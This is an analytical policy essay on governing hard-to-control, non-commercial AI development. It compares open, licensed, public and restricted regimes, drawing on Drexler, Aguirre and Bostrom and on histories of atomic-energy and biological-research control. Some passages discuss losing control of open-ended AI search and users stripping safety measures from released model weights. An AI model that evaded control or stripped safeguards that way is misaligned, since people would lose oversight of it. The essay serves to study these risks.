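# Who may develop AI that is hard to control and has no ready market

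## The question, its terms and the possible regimes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data or experience how to do a task, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions a programmer wrote. Companies build most of the powerful systems and mean to sell them as products such as chatbots, coding assistants and translation services. Customers set some limits on what these companies make, since few people keep paying for a product that ignores their requests. Some AI development has no customers to set such limits. It may aim for a system that goes on inventing indefinitely, one that designs its own successors, or *superintelligence*, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. There are broadly four answers to the question of who may attempt this: anyone, licence holders, public bodies, or nobody.

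### Three properties that need not go together

Work has *no ready market* when nobody would pay for the result soon. This is a matter of degree, because investors sometimes fund a laboratory that has nothing to sell, hoping for revenue years later. The phrase "non-commercial development" can mean either that a developer has no product in prospect or that it has a saleable system it never offers to customers.

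A capability is *hard to control* when the builders of a system cannot reliably direct it, limit it or switch it off. A project is *separable* when its builders can divide it into parts and build and check each part safely on its own. Building a jet aircraft is separable because engineers can run the engines on a test stand before they carry anyone, and most of what they learn there also applies in flight.

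All three difficulties arise when a search algorithm in effect runs its own AI research programme, with general intelligence as the hoped-for result. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this kind of project as the ambitious end point of its field. The thousands of odd intermediate designs have no ready buyers. The experimenter cannot predict what the search will produce, and inspecting the pieces reveals little about the whole because the result depends on how everything in the search interacts.

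An AI agent instructed to make as much money as possible, with no other limits, would be at least as hard to control as the systems this report covers, but plenty of people would buy it. DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at the board game Go rather than to sell, and it has no real market and poses no control problem. So the lack of a market is a poor indicator of danger. It does affect who pays for the work and who gets to examine it, because rules about goods on sale will not apply to a system that nobody sells.

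### Can bounded services add up to general ability?

If builders could always get the benefits of a hard-to-control system from a set of separable ones, forbidding hard-to-control systems would sacrifice little. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case that they can. Its unit of analysis is the service, which Drexler described in a 2018 EA Global talk of the same title as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

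Drexler's argument starts from how developers already work. AI research consists of tasks that people do, such as searching for better network designs, running tests and reading user feedback. If AI gets better at human tasks in general, it also gets better at these, a few at a time, and speeds up AI development. The improvement happens across a development process that uses many tools, and no system has to rewrite itself. Once that process can produce a new service whenever somebody wants one, the collection of services is as general as any single mind could be. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. He points out that no single service needs every competence, as long as the world has a way to add new ones.

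Translation is his main example. A translation system takes in text, produces a translation, and then its task is finished. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but optimising it for quality and cost pushes it to spend all its computation on translating. Such a system can contain extensive knowledge of the world without planning to act in it. Its developers can also test it before release, restrict the information each component receives, decide how long it keeps a memory, and use independently built systems to criticise its output.

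Drexler also argues that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare all create demand for AI services, whereas the push for open-ended, self-directed agents comes from scientific curiosity and long-standing aspiration. If he is right, there is little market for the systems that are hardest to control. Agents built to make money are an awkward exception, and he concedes that people may well build them and that they present "particularly difficult problems".

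He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He expects that someone will build such agents unless others actively prevent it. Several services coupled together might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Still, a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the central claim and compares it with how institutions carry out large projects. In this framework, competing models draw up plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded pieces with fixed budgets, and others monitor the results. Human organisations have landed spacecraft on the Moon in roughly this way, without any one person understanding the entire project.

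The main objection to Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) concerns how developers came to build AI after 2019. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the report missed foundation models, which are large general models that a developer trains once, at great cost, and then adapts cheaply to many tasks. In the post's hypothetical example, automating any one task costs $1 trillion, so companies work through the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but almost everything else follows quickly.

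This weakens the case for separability more than the rest of the argument. Specialised services may be separable while the base model they share is not, and they may all inherit its flaws. A critic built on the same base model as the system it criticises is also a weaker check than Drexler had in mind. As the post also notes, however, only a few firms can afford to train the base model, which makes the work easier for a government to oversee.

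### Autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system

In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) draws the line differently. He wants governments to close off some AI development altogether, and he locates the risk in a combination of three properties. *Autonomy* is independence of action, *generality* is breadth of scope and adaptability, and *intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks. He suggests reading "AGI", usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomous general intelligence, and reserves the full term for a system that has all three properties at or above the level of top human experts.

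*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, classifies AI systems by whether they are autonomous, general or very capable. It treats systems with only one of these properties as the least worrying, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (very capable). Systems with two are more useful and riskier. The chapter argues that people could neither understand nor predict a system with all three, and that such a system could replace them outright.

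That last step is the contestable one. As Aguirre explains, present training methods give general systems an unpredictable range of behaviour. Developers trained GPT-4 to generate text, for example, and found abilities in it that they had neither predicted nor intended. But concluding that such systems are inherently uncontrollable requires the further premise that no arrangement of parts and checks could control them, which Drexler denies.

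Drexler's and Aguirre's proposals are closer than they look. Keep The Future Human also recommends composite systems, in which no component comes near AGI and only the supervised whole is both general and highly capable. Any autonomous component should come with a guarantee that gives its probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The two proposals differ on how capable systems should be allowed to become. Drexler would allow superintelligent ability so long as every task stays bounded, while Aguirre would stop well short of it. To enforce Drexler's condition, an inspector has to look inside a system and judge how its builders have organised it. Regulators can enforce a ceiling on capability with a cruder measure that outsiders can count, such as the computation used in training.

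### Why open-ended search gives up control

Some research seems inherently hard to divide into bounded tasks. In most machine learning, which Ecoffet and colleagues call *directed search*, a designer defines a score that reflects the desired result, and the computer adjusts a model until the score is high. In *open-ended search*, the designer sets up conditions in which new things keep appearing, often by imitating evolution, and hopes that a few will be valuable.

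Designers search this way because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will lead somewhere. For many years most AI researchers did not see the potential of deep neural networks, and a search that kept only what looked promising at the time would have discarded them. To keep such ideas, the designer has to reward something other than progress toward the goal, such as novelty or mere survival. This makes the search more creative, but each step in that direction also reduces the designer's control over where it ends up.

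Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can differ. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt. Explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves. Biological evolution, viewed as a project to produce intelligence, shows how each can differ from the next. It rewarded only survival and reproduction, and intelligence appeared in one branch. The intelligent animals then developed desires of their own and invented birth control. An experimenter who copies this method is more like the regulator of an economy than a product designer.

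The paper's evidence on how much control is lost in practice comes mostly from biology, and it is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about thirty generations, so people can sometimes shape what evolution has made. Cane toads, released in Australia to deal with a pest, did great ecological harm and did not reduce the pest. The paper proposes a direct test, which is to run a search for a while, copy it, continue each copy with different random choices, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they converge, a designer could predict the outcome and perhaps steer it. The three researchers offer few firm recommendations and say so, which seems right for a question this new. Their argument shows why control should be difficult, but it does not rule control out.

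### Four regimes and what they act on

A government that wants to influence the development of such AI could try to do so through chips, money, publications, people or *model weights*. Model weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model.

| Regime | Who may develop | What it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone, without asking permission | Nothing by compulsion; shared publications and weights let more people take part |
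| Licensed | Those who hold permission and meet its conditions | Chips, to find out who needs a licence; weights, at the point of release |
| Public | A state or international body, or those it directly funds | Money, people and publicly owned chips |
| Restricted | Nobody, for some or all of the work, for a time or for good | Chips, through caps; people and publications, through prohibitions and secrecy |

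Real policies mix these regimes. Aguirre combines caps on computation with tiered safety requirements and, as a financial measure, strict liability for the most dangerous systems. He would also welcome public and non-profit developers for the AI that these rules still allow.

The things on the list also differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. A government that wrongly stops a shipment of chips can let the next one through. But Keep The Future Human points out that once model weights are public, users can generally strip out the safety measures, and nobody can recall the copies. Published ideas are just as hard to recall, and people take what they know to their next employer. Chips are the easiest to watch because only a handful of companies make the specialised kind.

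This is why so many proposals count computation. The unit is the *FLOP*, one addition or multiplication of two numbers at some level of precision. In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that training models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Laws use such thresholds to define *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

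To see what a threshold of 10^26 FLOP means physically, assume a chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds

2.5×10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 29 days

One such chip would need nearly eight thousand years to reach the threshold. The threshold therefore excludes students, start-ups and nearly every university, and applies to organisations that can run a very large data centre for weeks.

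A computation threshold is still a rough instrument. Aguirre notes that a chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic, so a rule has to specify which kind of operation it counts (he suggests 16-bit). Better algorithms and data reduce the computation a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. A developer can also use more computation after training, by having the model work longer on each question. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of one reasoning test. At the upper figure, ten thousand puzzles would take as much computation as the entire training run in the example, and none of it would count towards a training threshold. He therefore wants caps on operation as well as on training.

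### Three tests, and where they conflict

We assess each regime on three criteria. *Safety* is how far the regime lowers the chance of serious harm, including loss of control over a system. *Innovation* is how much useful discovery it allows, and how soon. *Legitimacy* is whether the people affected have reason to accept who decides and how, and it includes accountability and fair procedure.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the obvious conflict between safety and innovation with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and it discovers a lot, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. Restriction also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that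 cures for diseases would arrive later without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

The conflict between safety and legitimacy is clearest in the debate about openness. Openness here means sharing code, ideas and results. It differs from an open regime, in which a company needs no one's permission to develop AI but may keep everything secret. Bostrom's chief worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is that sharing narrows the gap between competitors. Suppose a control method needs six months of extra work after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a long lead can stop and do the work, but in a close race a developer who stops loses the lead to somebody less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will continue without the control method. Any safety measure that makes a system slower creates the same problem.

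A long lead makes a pause possible, but it also puts one group far ahead of everybody else. Openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI and shapes the future to suit itself. It also lets outsiders look for faults. Bostrom thinks this may help safety work more than capability work, since developers get plenty of feedback on performance but much less on safety. If every developer expects a share of the benefits, each also has less reason to cut corners to be first.

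Bostrom's answer depends on what developers share. He thinks they should be open about safety techniques and about a project's goals and governance. Sharing code and scientific results is more troublesome, mostly in the last stages before very advanced AI, when it would make the race closer. A promise of openness protects nobody against a monopoly if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment, which is a problem for any plan to share now and close up later. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but it also helps a government see when to take a project over. If everyone has the algorithms, who leads depends on computing power, which governments can partly control. On balance he thinks closer competition would increase existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He calls his conclusions tentative, and they rest on reasoning about incentives,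 not on observed races.

Innovation and legitimacy can also conflict, even when safety is not the main issue. Bostrom mentions the European debates about genetically modified crops. Technocrats may say that a useful technology would have advanced with fewer obstacles if scientists and political elites had led the discussion. Supporters of direct democracy reply that such decisions are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and officials, who may have interests of their own. Bostrom does not take a side. The democratic argument is somewhat stronger for AI that is not sold as a product, because people cannot reject it by buying something else, as shoppers who dislike modified crops often can.

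## Atomic energy: from state monopoly to licences

In 1945 the United States faced a similar choice over atomic energy. It had just destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, and nobody had yet built a civilian power station. The technology's commercial value was uncertain, and governments had paid for almost all of the work. Over the next thirty years American officials proposed an international monopoly, set up a national one instead, and then licensed private companies while keeping weapons for the state.

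Control of the atomic bomb looked feasible because whoever controlled the uranium and the plants that processed it would control the bomb, even if every physicist knew the theory. A bomb needs *fissile material*, whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction because each one that splits releases neutrons that split others. The two practical kinds were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and has to be separated from the much more common uranium-238, a process called *enrichment*. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. The wartime project had needed enormous plants to produce both materials, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.

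### Dangerous and safe activities

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how international control of atomic energy might work. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. In under eight weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

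The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to own and run every dangerous activity, so that an inspector who found anyone else running an enrichment plant would not have to work out what it was for. They rejected a plan in which each country would promise not to make bombs, run its own plants and let inspectors in. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so that plan would depend on what the operators intended, and the consultants expected it to breed suspicion and deceit. In the letter accompanying the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope.

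They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems, either as built or after subtle alterations: obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissile material of suitable quality, or turning that material into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted, as did enrichment, the reactors and separation plants that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.

An activity counted as safe if it could not physically contribute to a weapon, even if its operators wanted it to and had very little supervision. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science. Small research reactors also qualified, because they held too little material for a bomb and ran at too low a power to make more. The consultants were less sure about large power reactors, but were willing to call them safe if the fuel was *denatured*.

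Denaturing meant adding a substance to fissile material so that it was useless in a bomb but still usable as reactor fuel. The consultants acknowledged that someone with a complex plant and considerable skill could remove the additive. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They also accepted that better bomb designs might one day work with denatured material.

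*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations written to draw lessons for AI, says that denaturing is not technically possible, although people at the time believed it was. That seems too strong for uranium, because uranium diluted with enough uranium-238 must be enriched again before it will work in a bomb. It is fair for plutonium, because weapon designers can use the plutonium that ordinary power reactors produce. So the most commercially important item on the safe list depended partly on denaturing, which does not work for plutonium.

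The consultants themselves pointed out another problem. The fuel for safe reactors could come only from dangerous plants, which would generate power as a by-product. They estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the international authority would end up with roughly half of all atomic power. Different people could do the safe and dangerous work in different places, but the safe work could not be done without the dangerous work. A similar objection applies to Drexler's bounded AI services, since many safe services may depend on one unsafe base model.

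*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also says that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed". The consultants wanted the authority to do its own research, including research on explosives, because an agency that fell behind would not notice when a safe activity had become dangerous. They also wanted its plants spread across many countries, so that no single country would inherit them all if the system collapsed.

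Some Americans asked why the United States should give up its lead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the loss of that lead as inevitable and international control as speeding it up. Under the plan, the country would share information in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

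### What Baruch changed and why the talks failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech of 14 June, now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment, whereas the United Nations Charter let any of the five great powers block a penalty, even one against itself. Baruch reasoned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate.

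The consultants had left out enforcement because, according to the Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*, they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. The department's historians call adding enforcement Baruch's one major change, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe find several. In their account, he reduced what the authority would own, gave private industry more of the mining and refining, and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

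Baruch's speech supports Zaidi and Dafoe on ownership, because he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He was vaguer about mining than they suggest. He wanted the authority to bring uranium "under its dominion" but left the exact arrangements to depend on local geology and economics. The survey may have mattered more than ownership or mining because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up very little.

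The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) records that he proposed a treaty forbidding the use, production and possession of atomic weapons and requiring countries to destroy existing stocks within three months. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific and industrial information, and a second would work on policing and sanctions. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

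Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Gromyko wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had agreed how to check on the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Baruch said a treaty that merely outlawed the weapon would repeat earlier failures to disarm by promise alone.

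In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, according to documents from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

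The negotiations would probably have failed without the argument over the veto. Time magazine's *Atomic Age* reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility about the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worth little, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb. By the middle of 1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda.

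The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. We can't tell from this history whether an international authority would have kept the peace, since nobody ever created one. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

### A national monopoly, then private reactors

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* while the diplomats were still negotiating. It became law on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act begins by stating that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined". It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body that took over the wartime project from the army.

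The Commission owned all the fissile material in the country and almost every plant that could produce it in quantity. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. The Act also defined information about weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power as *restricted data*. Such information was secret from the moment somebody produced it, even in a private laboratory, unless the Commission decided otherwise. Disclosing it carried severe penalties, and some proposals to ban superintelligence copy the prison terms in nuclear law.

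This regime was almost entirely public. Companies could work for the Commission as contractors, but they could not build atomic businesses of their own. The regime did not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb for long, because controlling American uranium and scientists did not stop a Soviet programme. By 1954 Britain was building power reactors, the Soviet Union had a small one running, and American companies wanted to take part.

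Congress let private companies into atomic energy through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. One of its stated aims was to "strengthen free competition in private enterprise", always subject to national defence. The government kept its monopoly on weapons and its title to *special nuclear material*, the Act's name for plutonium and enriched uranium. A company could therefore own a reactor, but it could not own the fuel inside until Congress allowed this in 1964.

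Nuclear law, unlike product law, also covers developers with no customers, which makes it particularly relevant to technology that nobody sells. Under the heading *Atomic Energy Licenses*, the U.S. Code (2015) makes it unlawful to manufacture, possess, use, import, export or transfer a reactor without a licence. A university that builds a reactor for its own students needs a licence, just as an electricity company does.

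### Commercial and research licences

The 1954 Act required everyone to have a licence, but its rules differed between applicants. Section 103 covered commercial reactors. The Commission first had to find that a type of reactor had practical value for industry. Applicants then had to show that their work served a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it used, agree to follow the safety standards, and share technical data with the Commission. A licence could last up to forty years. The Attorney General also reviewed commercial applications to check whether a licence would help someone build a monopoly.

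Section 104 dealt with medical therapy and research. It is still in the U.S. Code, in the title *The Public Health and Welfare*, and requires the regulator to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" on researchers as its duties to defence and public safety allow. The rules must also permit "widespread and diverse research and development". Researchers still need a licence, which the regulator must refuse to anybody whose work would endanger defence or public health, and to any organisation under foreign control.

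Light regulation of research made sense for reactors because those with no customers were usually less dangerous. Most research reactors are small. Many produce thousands of times less heat than a large power station, and they contain much less radioactive material that could be released in an accident.

Even so, the Commission soon licensed full-sized power stations as research and development. Until 1970, part of section 104 also covered reactors that would help to demonstrate practical value. The Commission used it for power stations while it put off making the formal finding that section 103 required for commercial licences. These stations had much the same safety reviews as commercial plants would have had, but they avoided the antitrust review. For sixteen years, power stations counted as research mainly because the Commission had not made that finding. In 1970 Congress dropped the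 requirement for a finding and sent new commercial plants through section 103.

In 2019 Congress drew a more exact line between research and commerce. It allowed reactors with research licences to sell services and energy, provided that these sales recovered no more than 75 per cent of the annual cost of owning and operating the reactor, and energy sales alone no more than 50 per cent. The owner of a reactor that cost $10 million a year could recover at most $7.5 million this way, and would have to find the other $2.5 million from sources such as grants, teaching or research contracts. A reactor can therefore be partly commercial and still keep its research licence, and an accountant can check whether it stays within the limits.

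This rule would be a bad one to copy for AI. A laboratory that spent billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence and sold nothing would qualify for the lightest regulation. The rule suits reactors only because research reactors tend to be small, whereas a non-commercial AI project can be any size. The 1946 consultants had a better test, based on how much fissile material an installation held and could make. An AI law could likewise reserve its lighter research licence for projects below a certain scale or level of ability, whatever they earn.

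### One agency as promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage "widespread participation" in atomic energy and also to protect the public from it, two jobs that were hard to combine. Congress gave the Commission divisions to develop civilian uses and an Inspection Division to check whether licensees obeyed the rules, and all answered to the same five commissioners. Each time the commissioners delayed a reactor for safety reasons, they set back a programme they were also responsible for advancing.

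The conflict showed as early as 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be confident it could operate there safely. The commissioners granted a construction permit anyway and kept the advice from the public. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, but people living near a proposed reactor had reason to wonder whether the Commission was withholding other information.

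Trust fell further in the early 1970s. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission's licensing rules did not comply with a new environmental law. Long public hearings soon afterwards revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work in a serious accident. Critics could now cite the Commission's own staff as evidence that it played down safety problems to keep reactors on schedule.

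Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split was in tension with the reasoning of 1946, when Lilienthal's group and Baruch wanted the controller to be a leading developer as well, because they thought only an agency at the forefront could recognise misuse. They were right that a regulator with no expertise depends on the companies it regulates. But an agency that builds and promotes a technology has something to lose when it finds a fault. Congress dealt with part of the problem by giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office, so that it could test safety claims without being responsible for the industry's growth. Any public body that both built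 advanced AI and decided whether that AI was safe would face the same conflict, which makes it relevant to current proposals for an international AI monopoly.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Atomic energy was in some ways politically easier to control than AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states funded and controlled the technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. In 1946 Congress could create a monopoly without closing an existing industry. AI is already used across the economy, so a government takeover would disrupt many businesses. The public had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, whereas the accident risks of AI are harder to picture and depend more on theory. This makes it harder to win support for drastic controls before something goes badly wrong.

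Rivals also have different incentives to keep developing the two technologies. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more of them add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state. But they judge that today's great powers have more compatible political systems than those of 1946 and know more about each other, which should make agreement somewhat easier.

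Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that won the race to superintelligence might lose control of it, a danger that Baruch did not have to consider. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to slow down. Stalin and Truman had no such reason, since neither expected to lose control of his own bombs.

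The comparison is weakest on inspection. Baruch expected a forbidden plant to be an "unambiguous danger signal", because only the authority would have a lawful use for one. A data centre that trains a forbidden model can look from the outside much like one that serves ordinary customers. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and existing tests of its abilities are imprecise.

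Specialised chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, but a fixed limit on computation loosens as algorithms improve. Suppose that better methods halve the necessary computation every year, and that a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP today. After five years it would take 10^26 ÷ 2^5, or about 3×10^24 FLOP, so a threshold left at 10^26 would be 32 times too high. The limits on atomic energy were bound to change too, but a limit on AI computation would have to change much faster, and each reduction would bring more people under it.

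Denaturing also has a rough equivalent in AI. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then release its weights, much as the international authority would have distributed denatured fuel. But reversing the denaturing would take an industrial plant, and users can generally strip the safety measures out of a published model with far less equipment. A company has more control if it sells access to the model and keeps the weights private, but it still has a version without the safety measures, and so does anyone who steals a copy.

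The hardest difference to overcome between AI and nuclear material is that model weights can be copied. If someone steals ten kilograms of plutonium, an inspector who checks the owner's stock can find the shortage. But a thief can copy model weights while leaving the originals in place, then make a thousand more copies by the end of the day. In this respect AI is more like a microbe than uranium, because anyone with a sample of a microbe and some skill can grow more.

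## Dangerous biological research

American officials have mostly controlled risky biological research through its funding, rather than by tracking a scarce material as they did with uranium. Much of this research has no product in prospect, so governments and charities pay for it, and they can attach conditions to a grant or refuse to give one. Those conditions do not bind anyone who can fund the work another way.

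### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make *recombinant DNA* by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out. He did not know, and he postponed the experiment.

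In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not have in nature. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven had no power to enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and signers of the letter ran several of them.

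About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. They replaced the pause with a scale on which riskier experiments needed stronger containment. Physical containment meant equipment and buildings that keep organisms in. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out much of what worried non-biologists.

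The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar scale into guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of weakened host. A laboratory could compensate for a lower level of containment by using a weaker host. Copying random fragments of monkey DNA, for example, required either P4 containment and a host of the middle grade, or P3 containment and a host of the weakest grade. The guidelines forbade a few experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

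NIH could withdraw money from anyone who broke the guidelines, but it had no such power over companies. Most companies promised to follow the guidelines voluntarily. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have made them binding on companies, but passed none.

Evidence soon accumulated that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could not easily become an epidemic germ, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the hazards that Berg's group feared. This could mean that the danger was never serious or that the precautions worked. Either way, the pause seems to have delayed the field only a little, since recombinant human insulin was on sale by 1982.

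The guidelines still exist, but *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) proposes to replace them after nearly fifty years with a policy covering all biohazards, including natural pathogens. It describes the guidelines as the foundation of American biosafety. The legal basis would stay the same. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) describes both as conditions of an award, binding on institutions that NIH supports.

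### Cambridge asks who decides

Scientists at Asilomar decided both how dangerous the experiments were and how much danger was acceptable. Judging the danger takes expertise, but it is much less obvious that experts should decide how much of it is acceptable, particularly when other people live near the laboratory.

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in its biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 work, and later extended the halt. The city manager appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, a nun and a man who ran a heating-oil business.

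The board questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additional precautions, and the council put this into law in February.

The ordinance covered everybody in Cambridge who did recombinant DNA research, whoever paid for it, which Congress had failed to achieve for the country. People exposed to the risk had also heard the arguments and agreed to it. A critic could still say that the city wasted half a year, since the residents ended up close to NIH's original position. The dispute did not drive the industry away. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, though the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably had more to do with that than the ordinance did.

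A city can consent to the risk of a laboratory accident, because the first victims would be local. If the danger had been a pandemic, Cambridge could not have consented for Boston, let alone the world.

### The funding pause of 2014

The controversial kind of *gain-of-function* research makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Researchers usually do it to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, or to help prepare vaccines. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets. Researchers studying the virus voluntarily stopped work for about a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that the US government then issued new rules for them.

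Several accidents revived the argument in 2014. One laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) passed on anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead. Another contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. About twenty projects stopped, though NIH later let roughly half resume. The White House could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. Research on other pathogens continued, as did research abroad that the United States did not fund.

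The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a review framework ready. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Funding agencies had to refer to HHS any proposal likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and an HHS committee then gave the agency non-binding advice. The committee had reviewed three proposals by the time of the GAO report, all from the National Institutes of Health, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

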